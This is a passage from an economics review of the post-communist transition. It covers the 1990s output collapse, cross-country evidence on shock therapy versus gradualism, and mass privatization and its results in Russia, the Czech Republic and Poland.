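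Gorodnichenko and colleagues also applied their model to Poland and Hungary and found that the loss of Soviet trade explains at least half of the fall in output in both. Dani Rodrik's earlier estimate, which they cite, is lower. He put the loss at 7 to 8 percent of GDP in Hungary and Czechoslovakia and 3.5 percent in Poland, which would be about two fifths of Hungary's official fall and one fifth of Poland's. The estimates differ partly because Rodrik counted only the immediate loss, while the later model also includes its effects through wages and spending. The loss of trade also cannot explain all of Poland's slump, because output there had already dropped in 1990, before Soviet trade collapsed.

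Still, for Poland, Hungary and Finland, the collapse of the Soviet market came from outside. Neither a different pace of reform at home nor a different model of capitalism would have kept that market open.

### How much of the fall was real

Some of the decline happened only in the statistics. Managers under planning had reason to overstate output because their bonuses depended on it, while private owners had reason to understate it because they paid tax on it. Statistical offices counted large state factories well but kiosks, repair shops and small traders poorly. They also counted goods that people had bought only because the shops had nothing else, so when those goods disappeared, measured output fell more than living standards did.

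Poland's output fell by about 18 percent in 1990 and 1991 according to official figures, but by only about 7 percent according to one adjusted estimate. On the adjusted estimate, Rodrik's 3.5 percent would be half of the fall instead of a fifth.

A Carnegie Endowment (2000) paper goes much further, arguing that the Soviet economy was in far worse shape than most people understood and that output fell much less everywhere than the official figures suggest. By its corrected figures, Central Europe, Estonia and Russia had no contraction, while countries at war, such as Georgia and Tajikistan, probably lost 20 to 30 percent of their output. Blanchard and Kremer cite a study by Daniel Kaufmann and Aleksander Kaliberda that also adjusted for unrecorded business but put the decline across the former Soviet Union at 35 percent between 1989 and 1994.

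Russia's contraction seems to have been real, despite claims that there was none. Russian firms lost 10 percent of their working hours to complete stoppages in 1993 and 18 percent in 1994, about half of it because of a lack of demand. Death rates also rose steeply in those years. Some of the lost output, such as surplus tanks, was arguably worth little to anyone, but the people who had lived on the wages for making it would not be better off until they found new jobs.

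The choice of figures also affects the argument about speed. On official data, Uzbekistan and Belarus, which reformed little, did better than most of their neighbours. The Carnegie Endowment paper puts the fall in output in Belarus and Turkmenistan at more than 20 percent between 1991 and 1995, and finds a much stronger link between reform and performance than the official data show.

### What a slower reform could have changed

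Vietnam freed most prices and made its currency convertible in 1989, about as fast as Poland did, and its output did not fall. Freeing prices quickly therefore does not by itself cause a collapse. Popov also uses this case against the view that China grew because it reformed slowly. Vietnam had far less heavy industry to lose than Poland or Russia, and shorter supply chains to break. Uzbekistan, a large cotton grower, may also have had shorter supply chains, since cotton products scored lowest on Blanchard and Kremer's measure of complexity.

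Where industry was complex, their theory gives governments a reason to go more slowly. If a government can still punish suppliers who fail to deliver, it can keep a worthwhile factory running while better alternatives develop. If it promises to subsidize state firms for some time, suppliers and engineers have a reason to stay. Subsidies help only if good private firms are neither about to appear nor many years away. In the first case, protecting the old firms wastes money, and in the second, the old firms are not yet in danger.

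Blanchard and Kremer themselves advised against the subsidies, because subsidies keep the budget constraint soft and the taxes that pay for them slow the new private firms. Blanchard and Kremer also thought stopping all subsidies at once might be the only politically possible way to stop them.

A gradual reform of this kind also needs a government that firms still obey. The Chinese government kept that power, and the Polish state was weak but still collected taxes and controlled its central bank. The Soviet planners had lost most of their authority by 1991, before Gaidar freed prices. That year, 82 percent of Russian firms reported shortages. Some of these were the ordinary kind that planning always produced, but many deliveries had stopped because nobody could enforce them any longer. Blanchard and Kremer wrote in 1997 that a future reformer in Cuba or North Korea might still save some of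 the old production networks, but that in most of the former Soviet Union it was probably too late to restore them.

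## What the comparisons between countries show about speed

By the mid-1990s some of the former planned economies were growing again and others were still shrinking, so economists could start to check the arguments about the speed of reform against results. To compare the countries, they first had to measure each country's reforms numerically.

### Turning reform into a score

Most early studies used the index from de Melo, Denizer and Gelb's *Patterns of Transition from Plan to Market* (1996), which covers 26 countries from 1989 to 1994. Each country gets a yearly score from 0, for no reform, to 1, for full reform. Domestic prices and markets count for 30 percent of the score, foreign trade and the currency for 30 percent, and privatization, banking and private business for 40 percent. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which lends to the region, later produced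 nine indicators on a scale from 1 to just above 4. On its price indicator, a country scores 1 if its government controls most prices and 4 if it controls only a few.

On the first index, Poland scored 0.24 before its big bang, 0.68 after it and 0.86 in 1994. Russia went from 0.10 to 0.49 in 1992 and reached 0.66 in 1994.

Many early regressions used the sum of these yearly scores from 1989 to 1994, known as cumulative liberalization. Economists used this sum to test the effects of speed, but it also depends on when a country began reforming and how free its economy already was. A country that jumps to 0.8 in the first year and stays there gets 4.8. A country that stays at 0 for two years and then makes the same jump gets 3.2, although it moved just as fast. Poland, the best-known big bang, and Hungary, which reformed more gradually, both come to about 4, because Hungary had already freed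 more of its economy under communism and Poland caught up within four years.

### A correlation that disappeared

De Melo, Denizer and Gelb reported two paradoxes. Production fell further where governments subsidized firms to keep it up, and inflation was lower in countries that freed prices than in countries that did not. They also found that countries that liberalized more lost less output. Stanley Fischer and Ratna Sahay, quoted by Sieroń, similarly concluded in 2000 that faster reform brought a quicker recovery and higher growth.

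Aslund, Boone and Johnson (1996), in *How to Stabilize*, checked the result on 24 countries. At first it held, and each extra point of cumulative liberalization went with 1995 output higher by 13 percent of its 1989 level. But when they added yes-or-no variables for having belonged to the Soviet Union and having suffered a war, the estimated effect of liberalization fell to zero. For the same amount of liberalization, output was 32 points lower in former Soviet republics and 19 points lower in war-torn countries than in other countries. The equation now explained 77 percent of the differences in output between countries, up from 46 percent. Inflation also went with lower output at first, but that link disappeared too when they added both variables.

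The original correlation came mostly from comparing Central European countries, which had reformed more and lost less output, with former Soviet republics. Popov found no correlation within either group. Aslund and colleagues think the Soviet republics inherited worse economies. They guess that military industry made up as much as 25 percent of the Soviet economy, against 3 to 5 percent in eastern Europe.

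Speed may still have mattered despite this result. Fifteen of the 24 countries were former Soviet republics, and most of those reformed slowly. If slow reform damaged them all, the damage could show up in the coefficient on the Soviet variable instead of the one on the liberalization score. With so few countries, the regression cannot separate the effect of slow reform from the effect of having been Soviet.

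### Neighbours with similar starting points

Aslund and colleagues therefore compared countries that had started in similar positions. The table uses their figures.

| Country | Reform score before its biggest year of reform | Score after that year | Score in 1994 | Output in 1995 (1989 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 97 |
| Czech Republic | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 84 |
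| Hungary | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 84 |
| Romania | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 82 |
| Estonia | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 64 |
| Latvia | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 43 |
| Lithuania | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 39 |
| Russia | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 49 |
| Ukraine | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 48 |
| Belarus | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 52 |
| Uzbekistan | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 84 |

They point out that Poland did better than the rest of central Europe, Estonia better than the other Baltic states, and Russia better than Ukraine. They conclude that radical reform did not worsen the fall in output and may have reduced it.

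The first half of that conclusion holds up better than the second. The Czech Republic made a bigger jump than Poland and ended level with Hungary. Russia's lead over Ukraine is about one and a half points, well within the error of these statistics, and Belarus did better than both. The only former Soviet republics that lost less than 40 percent of their output were Estonia, which reformed fastest, and Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, which were among the slowest to reform.

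The labels also depend partly on results. Aslund and colleagues call a reform radical if the liberalization score jumped and inflation came down quickly. Latvia and Lithuania made the same jump of 0.22, and Lithuania had the higher score by 1994, but Latvia counts as radical and Lithuania as gradual because Latvia controlled inflation sooner. Russia and Bulgaria both attempted radical reform, but their governments were too weak to keep it going for more than about a year. Both are classed as gradual reformers, so the fast group leaves out two failed attempts at speed. A government choosing a strategy in 1991 could not know whether it would be able to finish, so it had to consider the risk of collapsing halfway, even if one thinks a programme should not be judged by countries that abandoned it.

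Their finding about timing is firmer. Countries that began reforming early slumped early and were the first to grow again. A study that stops in 1995 therefore compares Poland in its fourth year of growth with Ukraine just after its first serious reform.

### The slump and the recovery

Popov estimates that starting conditions explain over 60 percent of the differences in performance between countries, and that adding inflation and the strength of the state raises the share explained to over 85 percent. He measures starting conditions by income per head before the transition and by inherited distortions. The distortions measure adds up military spending above 3 percent of GDP, how far the country's industrial structure and openness to trade were from what would be normal in a market economy, and its dependence on trade within the Soviet Union and the communist bloc.

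The 60 percent figure means that someone who knew only a country's situation in 1989 could have predicted most of how it would do. But Popov's own charts show that countries with bigger distortions also liberalized less. If bad starting conditions led governments to reform slowly, and slow reform then hurt output, the 60 percent includes that harm.

*Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* (Popov 2007) compares 28 countries, including China, Vietnam and Mongolia, over two periods. From 1989 to 1996, liberalization had no significant effect on output after controlling for distortions, inflation and the state of institutions. From 1995 to 2005, the inherited distortions stopped mattering and liberalization started to help. A one-point rise in a country's liberalization score during those years was associated with 2005 output higher by 26 to 29 percent of its 1995 level.

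Popov had expected this pattern, because fast price reform can close old industries sooner than investment can build new ones. But some of the growth behind the second half of the pattern may have been a rebound that would have happened anyway. The countries that raised their scores most after 1995 were mainly those that had reformed least before, and many were former Soviet republics recovering from deep slumps. Popov controls for the depth of the earlier slump in some of his equations, and the effect remains.

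Popov also tried to find out whether liberalization caused the results or followed from them. He used democracy to predict how much each country liberalized, then estimated how output varied with that predicted liberalization. By this method, more liberalization by 1995 meant a deeper slump. That would be strong evidence against speed if democracy affected output only through liberalization, but his other equations show democracy also lowering output directly where the rule of law was weak. The method may therefore attribute to liberalization harm that democracy did. When he puts both variables in the same equation, the effect of liberalization is slightly positive and statistically insignificant.

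### Adding up the estimates

*Does reform work?* (Babetskii and Campos, 2007) collects 321 estimates of reform's effect on growth from 43 studies. About a third were positive and significant, a third were negative and significant, and a third were not significant. Studies that took account of institutions and starting conditions were less likely to find that reform helped growth. The estimates also varied with how each study measured reform.

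Babetskii, now under the Czech spelling of his name, later went further. Babecký and Havránek (2013), in *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, gathered 537 estimates from 60 studies of 26 countries and separated short-run effects from long-run ones. One common form of the equation in these studies is

g(t) = α + β[R(t) − R(t−1)] + δR(t−1) + γZ(t) + ε.

Here g is a country's growth in year t, R is its reform score, Z stands for the other factors the researcher takes into account, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The short-run effect, β, is how a change in the score affects growth in the same year. The long-run effect, δ, is how the level already reached affects growth from then on.

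Because the studies use different scales, Babecký and Havránek converted every estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The formula is r = t/√(t² + df), where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of variables. The average was −0.05 in the short run and 0.15 in the long run. By their rough calculation, a typical reform reduced growth by about 0.4 percentage points at first and raised it by about 0.3 points later, so the gains made up for the early loss after a little over a year. Opening up foreign trade and capital flows led to short-run losses about 20 percent smaller and long-run gains about 40 percent larger than those of the average reform. The overall pattern held after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

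These correlations are small. If the true long-run correlation is 0.15, researchers need about 180 observations to expect a statistically significant result. A single comparison of 28 countries is usually too small to detect it, which helps explain why the individual studies disagreed so much.

Iwasaki and Kumo made the broadest comparison, using 3,279 estimates from 123 studies. Reform policies had a small but significant positive effect on growth, while inflation and armed conflict had strongly negative ones. The inflation result supports quick stabilization, which was one part of the big bang, though weak growth may also cause inflation, since a government whose tax revenue collapses may print money.

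They also sorted the 28 countries of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union by the path of their output over 25 years, without looking at policy. The eleven countries in the best group were Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Estonia, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Turkmenistan and Belarus. The last three were among the slowest reformers. Russia fell in the middle group. According to Iwasaki and Suzuki, one of the main reasons the strategy debate never ended is that countries that followed radical advice did not perform clearly better or worse than those that followed gradual advice.

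### The effect of reform and the effect of speed

Most of these estimates measure whether reform helped, and gradualists never denied that it would. Any conclusion about speed drawn from them depends on an assumption in the equation.

Suppose a country has four reforms to make, and each lowers growth by 0.4 points in its first year and raises it by 0.3 points in every later year. If the country makes all four at once, it loses 1.6 points in the first year and gains 1.2 in each of the next three, for a net gain of 2 points after four years. If it makes one reform a year, the net gain over the same period is only 0.2 points. The big bang necessarily does better here because the equation sets the first-year loss from four reforms made together at exactly four times the loss from one.

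Gradualists instead think the cost rises more than in proportion to the size of the step, because workers, capital and officials can only adjust so fast. In the example, reforming in steps is better if making four reforms together costs more than about eight and a half times as much as making one. An equation that assumes proportional costs cannot test the gradualists' claim.

Popov cites a 1997 study by de Melo, Denizer, Gelb and Tenev, which found that a liberalization step hurt growth overall only if it more than doubled a country's previous liberalization score. Poland's score almost tripled in 1990, and its output fell 11.6 percent that year. Hungary's score rose by two thirds, and its output fell 3.5 percent. But Poland was also fighting very high inflation, and by 1995 it was well ahead of Hungary. Popov also cites Heybey and Murrell (1999), who estimated the effect of speed separately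 from the effect of the amount of reform. Both effects were positive but not significant, and the effect of speed was the less significant of the two.

### Which governments could move fast

How fast a government liberalized was closely related to its country's circumstances. Popov cites work by Hernández-Catá that predicted 85 percent of the differences in liberalization scores from distance to Western markets, the degree of political reform, the size of the shadow economy and the region. Only the remaining 15 percent can show the effect of reform itself, and some of that is measurement error. Political scientists traced much of the difference in speed to the first free election, with liberalization following where reform parties won.

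Growth also made reform easier. *Reform Redux* (Campos and Horváth, 2006) covers up to 25 countries from 1989 to 2001 and finds that those with growing economies went further in privatizing and in opening up to foreign trade and capital. A government could more easily continue reforming when its economy was recovering, and often stopped in a deep slump. Either pattern would produce a correlation between reform and growth even if reform had no effect on growth.

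Sieroń argues that in practice much gradualism was obstruction by elites who profited from half-reformed markets. This seems right about several former Soviet republics, but it weakens the comparison he draws from them. If the slow countries were mostly run by people who did not want reform, their poor results are little evidence of what a willing and capable government would have lost by taking longer. Hungary had one of the few such governments that did take longer, and its output in 1995 was about the same as that of the fast-reforming Czech Republic.

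The data cannot show how well the gradualist strategy of building market institutions before freeing markets would have worked. A Cato Institute review of 25 years of reform, which strongly favours speed, concedes that no post-communist country did this.

### Poland's growth

Supporters of speed rely most on the case of Poland. By Sieroń's figures, Polish income per head had risen 63 percent from its 1990 level by 2004 and 252 percent by 2024. It went from 29 percent of the American level in 1990 to 60 percent in 2023, and from 61 percent of Hungary's level to 109 percent.

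Measuring growth from 1990 slightly favors Poland, because the starting figure already includes the first year of its slump. The comparison with Hungary is more informative because the two countries had reached the same liberalization score by 1993, and speed is therefore a possible explanation for Poland's faster growth afterward. But over 30 years, the two countries' growth could also have differed for many reasons unrelated to the early 1990s.

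It is also unclear how much Poland's success supports the big bang as a whole. Privatization was slow, and Sieroń himself notes that the state still owns a relatively large share of the economy. He adds that inflation did not fall below 10 percent until the end of 1998, energy prices rose to market levels in several steps, and the budget deficit had returned to 6 percent of GDP in 1992. For that reason, he thinks the term "shock therapy" is a bit exaggerated.

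Godoy and Stiglitz (2004), as reported by Popov, found that among countries that had privatized to the same extent, those that had done it faster grew more slowly in the 1990s. Poland's slow privatization may therefore have helped it. Its experience is good evidence for freeing prices and trade quickly, but weak evidence for doing everything at once.

### Reform in the rest of the world

Newer studies have more cases because they look beyond the former communist countries. A 2026 research brief from the Cato Institute summarizes work by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues on 30 countries, including Poland, India after 1991 and New Zealand. They used an index of economic freedom that goes back to 1950 and looked for the shortest period in which each country's score rose by at least two points. Two points is about half or more of the gap between a heavily regulated economy and a fairly liberal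 one. They then tracked income per head in the years that followed.

According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?* (2026), market reforms had no effect or a modestly negative one for the first few years. The effect turned positive after three to five years and was large after ten to fifteen. Opening trade and finance had positive effects sooner than privatization did. The pattern holds for several ways of measuring reform.

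This is close to what Babecký and Havránek found for the transition countries, and it makes a long-run gain from market reform more believable. It does not settle whether faster reform works better, because Hartley and colleagues picked the most concentrated burst of reform in each country. They can compare countries before and after such a burst, but they cannot compare the burst with the same reform spread over 15 years.

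The other new results point the same way on average but vary a lot between countries. Kevin and Robin Grier found a sizeable gain over five and ten years in 49 cases of lasting reform, according to their abstract in Free Market Alternative's *The Washington consensus works* (2026). *Underperforming reformers* (Callais and Lawson, 2024) also looked at 49 large liberalizations and found that low or negative growth followed ten of them.

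*"Economic freedom" and economic growth*, a critique of the earlier literature, argues that much of the worldwide link between economic freedom and growth comes from a single shift to freer markets around the end of the Cold War. If that is right, worldwide studies partly count the post-communist countries a second time, and their larger samples add less evidence than they seem to.

### What the scores leave out

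All these results depend on the scores being sound. Campos and Horváth list several faults in the World Bank and EBRD indices. Country specialists set the scores by judgement, and a specialist who knows that a country is growing may see more reform there. The publishers do not explain exactly how they turn the data into scores, and they sometimes changed a score when the data had not changed. The indices also mix government policy with economic outcomes. Their data on foreign trade, for example, include both tariffs, which a government sets, and the volume of trade, which grows when the economy does well.

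Campos and Horváth built their own reform indices using only what governments did, then repeated several earlier studies with them. They found larger and more precise effects, although one would expect cleaner measures to shrink the estimated benefits of reform. Faults in the official scores therefore probably do not explain why reform appears to help growth. The new indices also showed many more reversals than the official ones, so the earlier data had made reform look steadier than it was.

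The specialists set the top score at the standards of advanced industrial countries, so a country's score measures how far it has moved towards the model that the reformers of 1989 had chosen. This limit matters more for lessons about fixed targets. A government that stopped partway because the mixed arrangement worked well, or that found a different arrangement better suited to its people, would get the same score as one that had merely given up. China kept a partly planned economy for years and grew faster than any of the others, and Popov reports that it remains an outlier in all his regressions.

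## How fast privatization worked and what it produced

The official reform scores recorded how much state property a country had privatized, but not how it had done so or who the new owners were. In less than a year, Russia privatized firms that employed nearly a third of its industrial workers, while Poland kept many of its large factories in state ownership for years.

### The case for speed

Britain and New Zealand had sold their state firms one at a time. According to *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries* (Hamm, King and Stuckler, 2012), World Bank officials thought this would take so long in eastern Europe that the political opportunity would pass. There were also few buyers, because hardly anyone in the region had large savings, many local politicians disliked selling to foreigners, and foreigners did not want most of the factories. About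 half of the post-communist countries therefore turned to mass privatization, in which the state gives firms away or sells them for very little, usually through vouchers that people exchange for shares.

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, explain the thinking behind the Russian programme, which two of them helped to design. They argue that state firms were wasteful because politicians gave them subsidies in return for keeping workers they did not need. A private owner loses profit on every unneeded worker, so politicians would have to pay more to keep those workers employed. Boycko and colleagues thought firms also needed competition, active shareholders and an end to cheap government credit to become efficient.

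The reformers moved fast for political reasons. Freeing prices and cutting budgets hurt people, while free shares were the one part of the reform that most people could see as a gain. A slow programme would have handed out too few shares to win much support.

Many reformers thought it mattered little who got the firms first. According to Boycko and colleagues, Sachs suggested in 1992 that it was unimportant which mass privatization scheme Russia chose, as long as it carried one out. Someone who values a factory more than its owner does can offer a price that leaves both better off, so factories should end up with capable owners whoever gets them first. This is a version of an argument by the economist Ronald Coase, and it holds only if people can make such deals cheaply and rely on them afterwards.

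### From voucher to share in Russia

Under a decree Yeltsin signed in June 1992, the Russian government first turned its large and medium-sized firms into companies with shares, all of which it owned at the start. Textile, food and furniture firms had to privatize, while oil and defence firms could do so only if the whole government agreed. Local governments got the small shops and sold them, mostly for cash.

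Each firm's workers and managers then chose how to divide the first shares. Under one option, workers got 25 percent of the shares free, but without votes, and top managers could buy 5 percent. Under another, workers and managers together could buy 51 percent, with votes, at 1.7 times the value of the firm's assets in its July 1992 accounts. Inflation had made this very cheap. About 78 percent of firms chose the 51 percent option, usually because they feared that outsiders would otherwise take control.

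Between October 1992 and January 1993, every Russian could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles from a savings bank for 25 rubles, then about 5 cents. Russians had collected about 97 percent of the vouchers by the end of January. Holders could bid their vouchers for shares in a firm, exchange them for shares in an investment fund, or sell them for cash.

Each firm held its own auction and accepted only vouchers. Most bidders handed in a voucher and took however many shares it bought at the final price. The average firm offered about 11,000 shares, or 22 percent of the total, and received about 5,300 vouchers, so each voucher bought about two shares. The state typically kept around a fifth of the firm. It was supposed to sell some of these shares to investors who promised to put money into the firm, but Boycko and colleagues say it often gave them to managers, their relatives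 and their friends.

In Russia, 18 firms went through auctions in December 1992 and 632 in June 1993. By October 1993 the country had privatized nearly 6,000 firms with 6.35 million workers.

### Who ended up in control

Two small surveys, covering 55 firms in total, measured share ownership after the auctions. Workers and managers held 70 percent on average in one survey and 61 percent in the other, while outside investors held 14 and 19 percent.

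Managers had the most power. In the first survey they owned about 17 percent of their firm, far more than the programme had given them, because they also bought shares at the auctions and from their workers, sometimes with money borrowed from the firm. The managers of one Moscow hotel disguised its name at auction, apparently to keep the price down so that they could buy more, but it still sold at the second-highest valuation of any firm up to July 1993. Many workers also let managers vote their shares, informally or under a formal trust.

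Boycko and colleagues expected workers who owned much of a firm to take its profits as higher pay. Earle, Brown and Telegdy (2008) found instead, in *Does Privatization Hurt Workers?*, that wages in Russian firms fell by 3 to 5 percent after privatization to domestic owners. They also found no sign of the job losses that workers had feared.

The ordinary voucher holder had even less influence. Two shares in the average firm came to about 0.004 percent of it, and a voucher sold for less than $10 until mid-1993. That was too little to justify travelling to a shareholders' meeting or studying a firm's accounts. The investment funds might have solved this problem by pooling many people's vouchers. But Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski's *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* surveyed 148 of them, with shares in about 5,000 firms, and found that they had little effect on how firms were run because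 insiders dominated.

The designers had foreseen part of this. They considered a scheme like one planned in Poland, in which a few large funds would each own big blocks of shares, but rejected it mainly because they expected managers to oppose it and politicians to capture the funds. They hoped that investors would instead build up large holdings by buying vouchers, and this happened in some of the biggest firms. Seven investors, who seemed to have business ties to one another, bought 28 percent of the truck maker ZIL.

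In 1993 Boycko and colleagues called privatization the most successful reform in Russia, but admitted that so far it was largely a formal transfer of ownership. The reformers could count the private owners they had set out to create. But they wanted those owners to press managers to run the firms well, and the count did not measure that.

Investors seem to have noticed the difference. At auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. A Russian manufacturer was worth roughly $100 per worker, compared with $100,000 for an American one. Russia's lower income could explain about a tenfold gap. Boycko and colleagues attribute the rest to investors' belief that workers, managers and the government would take about 99 percent of what should go to shareholders. That estimate is very rough, partly because only minority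 stakes were on sale, and those are worth less than controlling ones. But fear of losing property did matter, since the voucher price more than doubled after Yeltsin disbanded parliament in the autumn of 1993.

### What resale required

The hope that firms would pass to better owners depended on managers preferring to sell a healthy firm, but many could gain more by taking its assets. Suppose, as an invented example, that managers control a factory and own 17 percent of it, and that it would be worth 100 to a capable outside owner. If they sell their shares at full value, they get 17. If they instead sell the machines and materials very cheaply to a company of their own, they might take 30 and leave a factory worth 10. Their remaining shares are worth 1.7, so they end up with nearly 32, while 60 of the factory's value is lost. Managers who own 17 percent gain by taking 1 from the firm as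 long as the firm loses less than about 5.9 in value.

An outsider could still save the factory by paying 40 to the managers and 40 to the other shareholders. Everyone would do better than if the managers stripped it, and the outsider would get a factory worth 100 for 80. But the outsider must be able to register the shares, vote them, dismiss the managers, and stop them from emptying the factory before the sale goes through. If courts cannot ensure this, the outsider will offer much less, and stripping becomes the managers' best choice again. Resale could not work as planned until better courts existed, though some reformers expected the new owners to demand them.

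Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), three lawyers who had supported the policy, came to much the same view. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, they concluded that rapid mass privatization is likely to lead managers and controlling shareholders to enrich themselves at the firm's expense, unless a country already has good means of stopping them. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, also blame the starting arrangements, which gave too many shares to insiders and privatized firms whose boundaries made no commercial sense. Managers stripped assets from the most valuable firms too. In *Finance & Development*, McMillan notes that managers of the gas company Gazprom sold its gas deposits for a fraction of the billions they were worth.

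### Loans for shares

When the voucher programme ended in 1994, the state still held large stakes in many oil and metals companies. In late 1995 the government was short of money, so it borrowed from a few banks and put up shares in major companies as security. When it did not repay, the banks sold the shares, mostly to businesses connected with themselves. This scheme, known as loans for shares, gave a handful of well-connected businessmen large parts of some of Russia's most valuable companies.

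Many people see the loans-for-shares scheme as the scandal that spoiled Russian privatization and slowed the country's growth. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the officials and bankers who carried it out appear to have acted corruptly, but thinks the conventional view is wrong in most other respects. The scheme at least cannot explain what happened in the thousands of firms that had gone through voucher auctions earlier, because their managers were already in control by 1995.

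### Czechoslovakia and the investment funds

The Czechoslovak scheme avoided some of Russia's problems. It gave workers and managers no right to a majority of the shares. Citizens paid about $35 for a book of points, a fee meant to discourage people who had no real interest. They bid the points for shares over several rounds, and officials adjusted the prices between rounds. Most people handed their points to investment funds, which ended up with large blocks of shares. The first wave took place in 1992, and the Czech Republic held a second after the country split in 1993.

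On paper, these funds were the strong shareholders that Russia lacked. But the big banks owned the companies that managed many of the largest funds, and the state still held large stakes in those banks. A bank could therefore lend to a factory whose shares were held by a fund it managed through such a company, and it had reason to keep lending to a failing factory instead of forcing it to close or change. The state had officially given up the factories but still had influence over them through the banks.

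Fund managers usually owned little of their funds, so they had the same reason as Russian managers to strip firms of their assets. Czechs called this tunnelling, after the image of carrying assets out through a tunnel under a firm while the building still stood. A controlling shareholder might have the firm sell property cheaply to a private company, or lend that company money it would never repay.

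*Ownership, Control and Corporate Performance After Large-Scale Privatization* (Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar, 2004) found that few types of private owner improved the performance of Czech firms. Hamm and colleagues report that the state took back many voucher-privatized firms before selling them to foreigners. The Czech Republic remained one of the richest post-communist countries, but it had been rich to begin with. By 1999 it had the worst scores in Central and Eastern Europe for protecting property rights and for government effectiveness, and the slowest growth.

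### Poland's state firms

In 1990 Lipton and Sachs warned that Poland's stabilization could collapse without rapid privatization. They had good reason to worry, because state manufacturing provided 60 percent of the government's revenue. Politics then stalled the privatization of the large firms. At first, state firms seemed to confirm the fears by selling off assets and letting wages rise at the expense of profits.

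But the World Bank's economist in Poland at the time writes in the Brookings essay that large state firms led the recovery that began in late 1991. The finance ministry convinced managers that it would not rescue their firms, and imports forced the firms to cut costs. Managers also expected privatization eventually and wanted to show future owners that they were good at their jobs. A more flexible exchange rate, introduced 17 months into the transition, also helped exporters.

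People in Poland started many new private firms, and by the mid-1990s the private sector produced more than half of the country's output. Poland's mass privatization, which used large funds, began only in 1995 and covered about 500 firms.

Boycko and colleagues accepted in 1993 that Polish state firms were improving without privatization. They argued that this would not work in Russia, where politicians still had plenty of cheap money to buy favours from managers. That may well be right, but privatized Russian firms were still getting subsidies for keeping workers on, so changing the owner had not stopped politicians from buying favours.

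Poland's case supports tough budgets and competition more than state ownership. Managers of state firms behaved well partly because they expected private owners soon, and they might have acted differently if the government had announced that it would keep the firms permanently.

### What happened to productivity

The most careful evidence on firms covers nearly every manufacturing firm that began under state ownership in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. In *Does Privatization Raise Productivity?*, Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2005) compared how much each firm produced from all its inputs together before and after privatization, and also compared it with firms in the same industry that the state still owned. Later that year, in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, they also allowed for the possibility that each firm was already improving or declining at its own rate.

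| Effect of majority privatization on productivity | First estimate | Allowing for each firm's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | +28% | +15% |
| Hungary | +22% | +8% |
| Ukraine | +3% | +2% |
| Russia | −4% | −3% |
| Foreign buyers, all four countries | about +44% | +18% to +35% |

Governments tended to privatize their better firms first, so a simple comparison of private and state firms would credit privatization with differences that already existed. Correcting for firms' earlier trends cut the estimated gains from privatization in Romania and Hungary by about half or more, and a better correction might change the estimates again.

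Under domestic owners, productivity began to improve within a year in Hungary, Romania and Ukraine, but only after five years in Russia. Brown and colleagues think the pattern of results casts doubt on several of the usual explanations for when privatization works. Insider ownership may therefore not explain Russia's delay, even though Hungary, which mostly sold its firms one by one, often to foreigners, did much better.

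Foreign owners achieved large gains in all four countries, including Russia, where they faced the same courts and economy as other owners. This is evidence that it mattered who owned a firm. But some of the gain may come from foreigners choosing the firms with the best prospects, and the firms' past trends would not fully reveal those prospects.

These studies also leave out some effects. If managers move machines from a factory to their own new company, the studies count the factory's loss but not the new company's gain. And if a government stops subsidizing state and private firms alike, as Poland did, comparing the two groups misses the improvement they share.

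### Effects on growth and the state

Hamm and colleagues studied the economies of about 25 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2000. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if its programme covered at least a quarter of its large firms. After allowing for other differences, government spending was about 20 percent lower in mass privatizers, and income per person was about 16 percent lower.

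On one account, the state lost the firms' profits when it privatized them, and the new owners then avoided taxes or let the firms decline. A survey of managers from 1999 and 2000 fits this account. In countries with mass privatization, firms privatized to domestic owners were 78 percent more likely than state firms to barter, 56 percent more likely to owe back taxes, and 41 percent less likely to have invested.

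Weak states may have chosen vouchers because they could not manage anything else. If so, their weakness would explain the poor results. Hamm and colleagues found that none of their measures of early state weakness predicted mass privatization. But former Soviet republics were about three times as likely to choose it, and outside the former Soviet Union it had no clear effect on government spending. When they adjusted for the factors that led countries to mass privatize, the estimated loss of income rose from 16 to about 43 percent. They see this as support for their conclusion, but an estimate that changes so much with the method is not very precise.

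Lower government spending is an imperfect sign of a weaker state because cutting subsidies was one of the reformers' goals, so Hamm and colleagues also used managers' opinions of their governments. Managers in mass-privatizing countries were more likely to describe the government as inefficient, to doubt that it would protect property, and to report bribery.

The firm survey has no data from before privatization, and it counts every domestically privatized firm in a mass-privatizing country as mass privatized, even if insiders bought it directly. It also dates from about the time when, according to Brown and colleagues, productivity in Russia's privatized firms began to recover, so it may have measured those firms when they were performing near their worst.

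A World Bank official who had overseen mass privatization programmes agreed with the list of mass privatizers, except possibly for Romania, where Brown and colleagues found the largest gains.

Other economists used growth data to reach the opposite conclusion. Hamm and colleagues themselves report that *Privatization Methods and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (Bennett, Estrin and colleagues, 2004) found that voucher privatization was good for growth. Regressions on so few countries can easily give conflicting results. The evidence that Russian firms gained little for years is stronger, because it comes from following the firms themselves.

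## Which institutions had to come first

Because no court would stop Russian managers from stripping their factories of assets, many economists concluded that Russia had reformed in the wrong order. They argued with supporters of rapid reform about which institutions a country needs before it frees prices and sells state firms.

### The case for building institutions first

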